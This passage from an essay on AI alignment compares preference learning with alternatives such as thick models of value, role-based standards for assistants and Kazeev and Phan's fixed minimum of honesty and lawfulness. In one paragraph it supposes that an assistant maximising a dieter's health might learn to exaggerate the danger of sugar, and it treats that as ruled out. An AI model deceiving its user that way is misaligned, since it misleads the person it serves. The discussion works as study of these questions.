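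- It can drift, which means picking Arun for good reasons without deciding that productivity matters more. The system records the choice but continues to treat such pairs as hard.

Standard preference learning would record both responses as a preference for Arun over Bing and would change its weights in both cases. Chang also argues that the commitment has to be real, because committing to an option gives it value it didn't have before. In her view, a machine that perfectly predicted the commitment and acted on the prediction would still be misaligned.

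The same distinction would help the dieter's assistant. If she takes the biscuit tonight, she may be adopting a new policy or just making a choice for tonight, and the assistant shouldn't revise its view of her until it knows which. It would have to ask her, and she may not know. A committee may be equally unsure, after a long argument, whether it has committed to a policy.

### Which objections reach preference types

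Some of these objections apply to any framework built from preferences, and others only to one that ends in a single score.

| Objection | If the types stay separate | If they are merged into one score |
|---|---|---|
| Rankings carry no reasons | Applies to every type | Applies, and the type labels disappear too |
| Some values are incommensurable | Applies only within a type | Applies within and between types |
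| Rationality doesn't require a complete ranking | Does not apply | Applies |
| People's mistakes aren't random | Partly answered, since wanting and approving can conflict | Applies if the score comes from choices |
| Preferences change and absorb social norms | Applies, perhaps most of all to approving | Applies |

The table omits aggregation across people because a type framework for one person doesn't cover it. Much of the critique wouldn't apply to a framework that kept its preference types separate, but an assistant using that framework would still have to choose how to act.

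### Recording values instead of preferences

Some of the same researchers have since proposed recording values directly. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) calls for "thick models of value", which specify what counts as a value and how values relate to one another, but not which values people should hold. The paper compares these models to a grammar, which constrains how sentences are formed but not what people use them to say.

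Their main example comes from earlier work by Oliver Klingefjord and colleagues. A Christian girl who is considering an abortion asks ChatGPT for advice, and the researchers ask members of the public how it should respond. A preference would record only that someone ranks "advise her to keep the baby" above "advise her to have the abortion". Asking people for written principles would produce slogans such as "pro-life" and "pro-choice". Klingefjord and colleagues instead had a language model interview people about what they would pay attention to when choosing a reply. Some people who at first wanted to tell her that the Bible forbids abortion went on to mention whether she could talk to trusted, more experienced mentors and connect the decision to her own faith and conscience.

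The resulting record lists what a person attends to in a certain kind of situation, leaving out anything she cares about only as a means to something else. If the dieter said she wanted to lose five kilos, the interviewer would ask why. The interviewer might then record that she attends to whether she has the energy to play with her children, which would help the assistant decide about the doctor's pill.

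Participants also judged whether someone would become wiser by moving from one value to another in the same situation. The researchers used these judgements to build a network of values and find the ones that people considered wisest. Edelman and colleagues report that 89 per cent of a representative sample of Americans thought the process and result were fair, even if their own value didn't win.

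That is encouraging, but people may call a process fair without thinking that the record describes them well. The interviewer could also lead people towards gentle answers that nobody would object to. The judgements about wisdom are pairwise comparisons, much like preferences about values. The method improves on ordinary preference data mainly because the things it asks about are better described. Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that work on thick models is still mostly theoretical.

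Their case against plain text doesn't depend on this method. Suppose a student asks a chatbot for the answers to a take-home exam. An instruction to "be helpful" could justify giving the answers, refusing, or explaining the ideas. Without a statement of how helpfulness relates to learning and honesty, developers can't predict the response or work out afterwards what went wrong.

The psychologist Geoffrey Miller also proposes distinguishing kinds of value, but by their content. In *The heterogeneity of human value types*, he argues that food preferences and religious taboos, for example, are different enough that one representation may not suit both. Someone who dislikes olives might eat them to be polite or for a small payment, while someone whose religion forbids pork may refuse it at any price and be offended by the offer. Scoring both at −5 would lose that difference. Giving pork a very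 negative score would lose it too, because a large enough payment would still outweigh the score.

Charlie Steiner's objection to designing such representations by hand is a serious problem for a long list of preference types. It is less serious if a language model can learn from human writing that people don't haggle over taboos. Designers would then only have to decide which differences should change what the system does, though they would still need some way to check that the model had learned the right ones. Steiner's objection applies equally to Edelman and colleagues' grammar of values if it has to be written by hand.

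### Standards for a role

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* argues that an AI system should meet the standards appropriate to its role, rather than aim to satisfy a person's preferences, and that the people it affects should negotiate those standards. The paper argues that developers already work this way implicitly. When they ask annotators how well a reply follows instructions, the annotators judge whether it is a good reply of its kind, not whether it is what they want for themselves, and the model learns an approximate standard from their comparisons.

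For a general AI assistant, the paper suggests looking at what people expect of a good human assistant. A good assistant doesn't assume it knows what the user wants. When a choice is hard, it helps the user understand the options and doesn't pretend one is best. It puts the user's values ahead of a passing request, lets those values change without manipulating them, and refuses to harm other people for the user.

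Under this standard, the dieter's assistant would still need to learn her preferences and their types, because it can't put her values ahead of her passing requests unless it can tell them apart. But it would handle conflicts between her preferences differently. Under the 2018 proposal, the assistant would calculate a score for eating the biscuit, whereas a good assistant might remind her of what she said in the morning and then let her eat it.

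### The case for keeping preferences

The critics accept that learning a reward function is adequate for a limited system in a narrow setting, such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people readily trade quality against cost. Such tasks make up much of what people currently ask of assistants. Preferences also remain important to the critics' own methods, which rely on people's judgements as data.

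Preferences are also relatively easy to measure. Someone can compare two answers in seconds, and a developer can test a model by having it predict comparisons it hasn't seen. It is much harder to show that a record of someone's values is wrong. Edelman and colleagues reply that the advantage is smaller than it looks, because researchers have endless comparisons to choose from. To find out whether someone values integrity, a researcher might ask them to choose between telling the truth and being kind, but the researcher would need some idea of integrity to think of that question. They are right, but a badly chosen question still produces an answer that another researcher can check.

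A more important defence is that relying on preferences leaves people in charge of their own lives. If the dieter has thought about it and wants to spend her evenings eating biscuits, a theory of flourishing that implies she shouldn't isn't obviously a better guide. Chang replies that a narcissist could have consistent, well-informed preferences that always put himself first, so preferences reflect human values only when values constrain them. This is a good reason to limit what an AI does for him at other people's expense, but a weaker reason to overrule him about how he spends his own evenings.

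The alternatives also need a way to settle conflicts, and someone has to set the standards. Kazeev and Phan (2026) offer the most definite answer in *Position*, a workshop paper in favour of aligning AI with people's aspirations. They object that even coherent and widely shared preferences can damage a society, and that a negotiation among people with harmful values could end up endorsing those values. They therefore propose a fixed minimum. An AI should aim for competence, meaning that it solves the user's problem, and it must be factually accurate, honest and lawful. Within these limits, it can adapt to local customs and disagreements.

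Because the last three are limits, the AI can't break them to get better results. Suppose the dieter would stick to her diet if her assistant exaggerated the danger of sugar. An AI that maximised her health might learn to exaggerate it. Under Kazeev and Phan's rule, it could choose what to emphasise and when, but it couldn't tell her anything false. Kazeev and Phan are less strict about omissions, since European law sometimes requires search engines to leave out true information about people. In those cases, they would have the AI leave out as little as possible and disclose the omission where the law allows.

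Some of Kazeev and Phan's evidence doesn't show what people prefer. They cite a survey in which about nine in ten people in Iraq, Jordan, Lebanon and Egypt said getting a job through connections was common, but many of those people may wish it weren't. Kazeev and Phan accept that using connections is a sensible adaptation to bad institutions, and they want AI to follow what people aspire to instead of what they do. But an aspiration is also a preference, of roughly the type that Khambatta and colleagues measured when they asked people what they would ideally read. Part of the proposal is therefore a choice about which type of preference AI should follow.

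Kazeev and Phan reply that their standards, unlike attitudes to gender roles, can be checked against something other than opinion, such as whether forecasts come true or advice works. Such checks help measure an AI's accuracy, but they don't show that accuracy should come before kindness when someone is dying. Kazeev and Phan concede that their commitment to external benchmarks belongs to a particular tradition, and they defend it partly by arguing that AI developers have already accepted it in practice.

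*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* proposes that people negotiate the standards. Where they can't agree and an AI affects only its user, each person can have her own system. Where it affects others, the hope is that people will at least agree on minimal safety rules, which should be easier than agreeing on how to rank every outcome. Real negotiations are slow, so the paper also allows an AI to follow rules that people would have agreed to. Working out those rules requires predicting what each person would accept, and the evidence will include what people choose, say and approve of.
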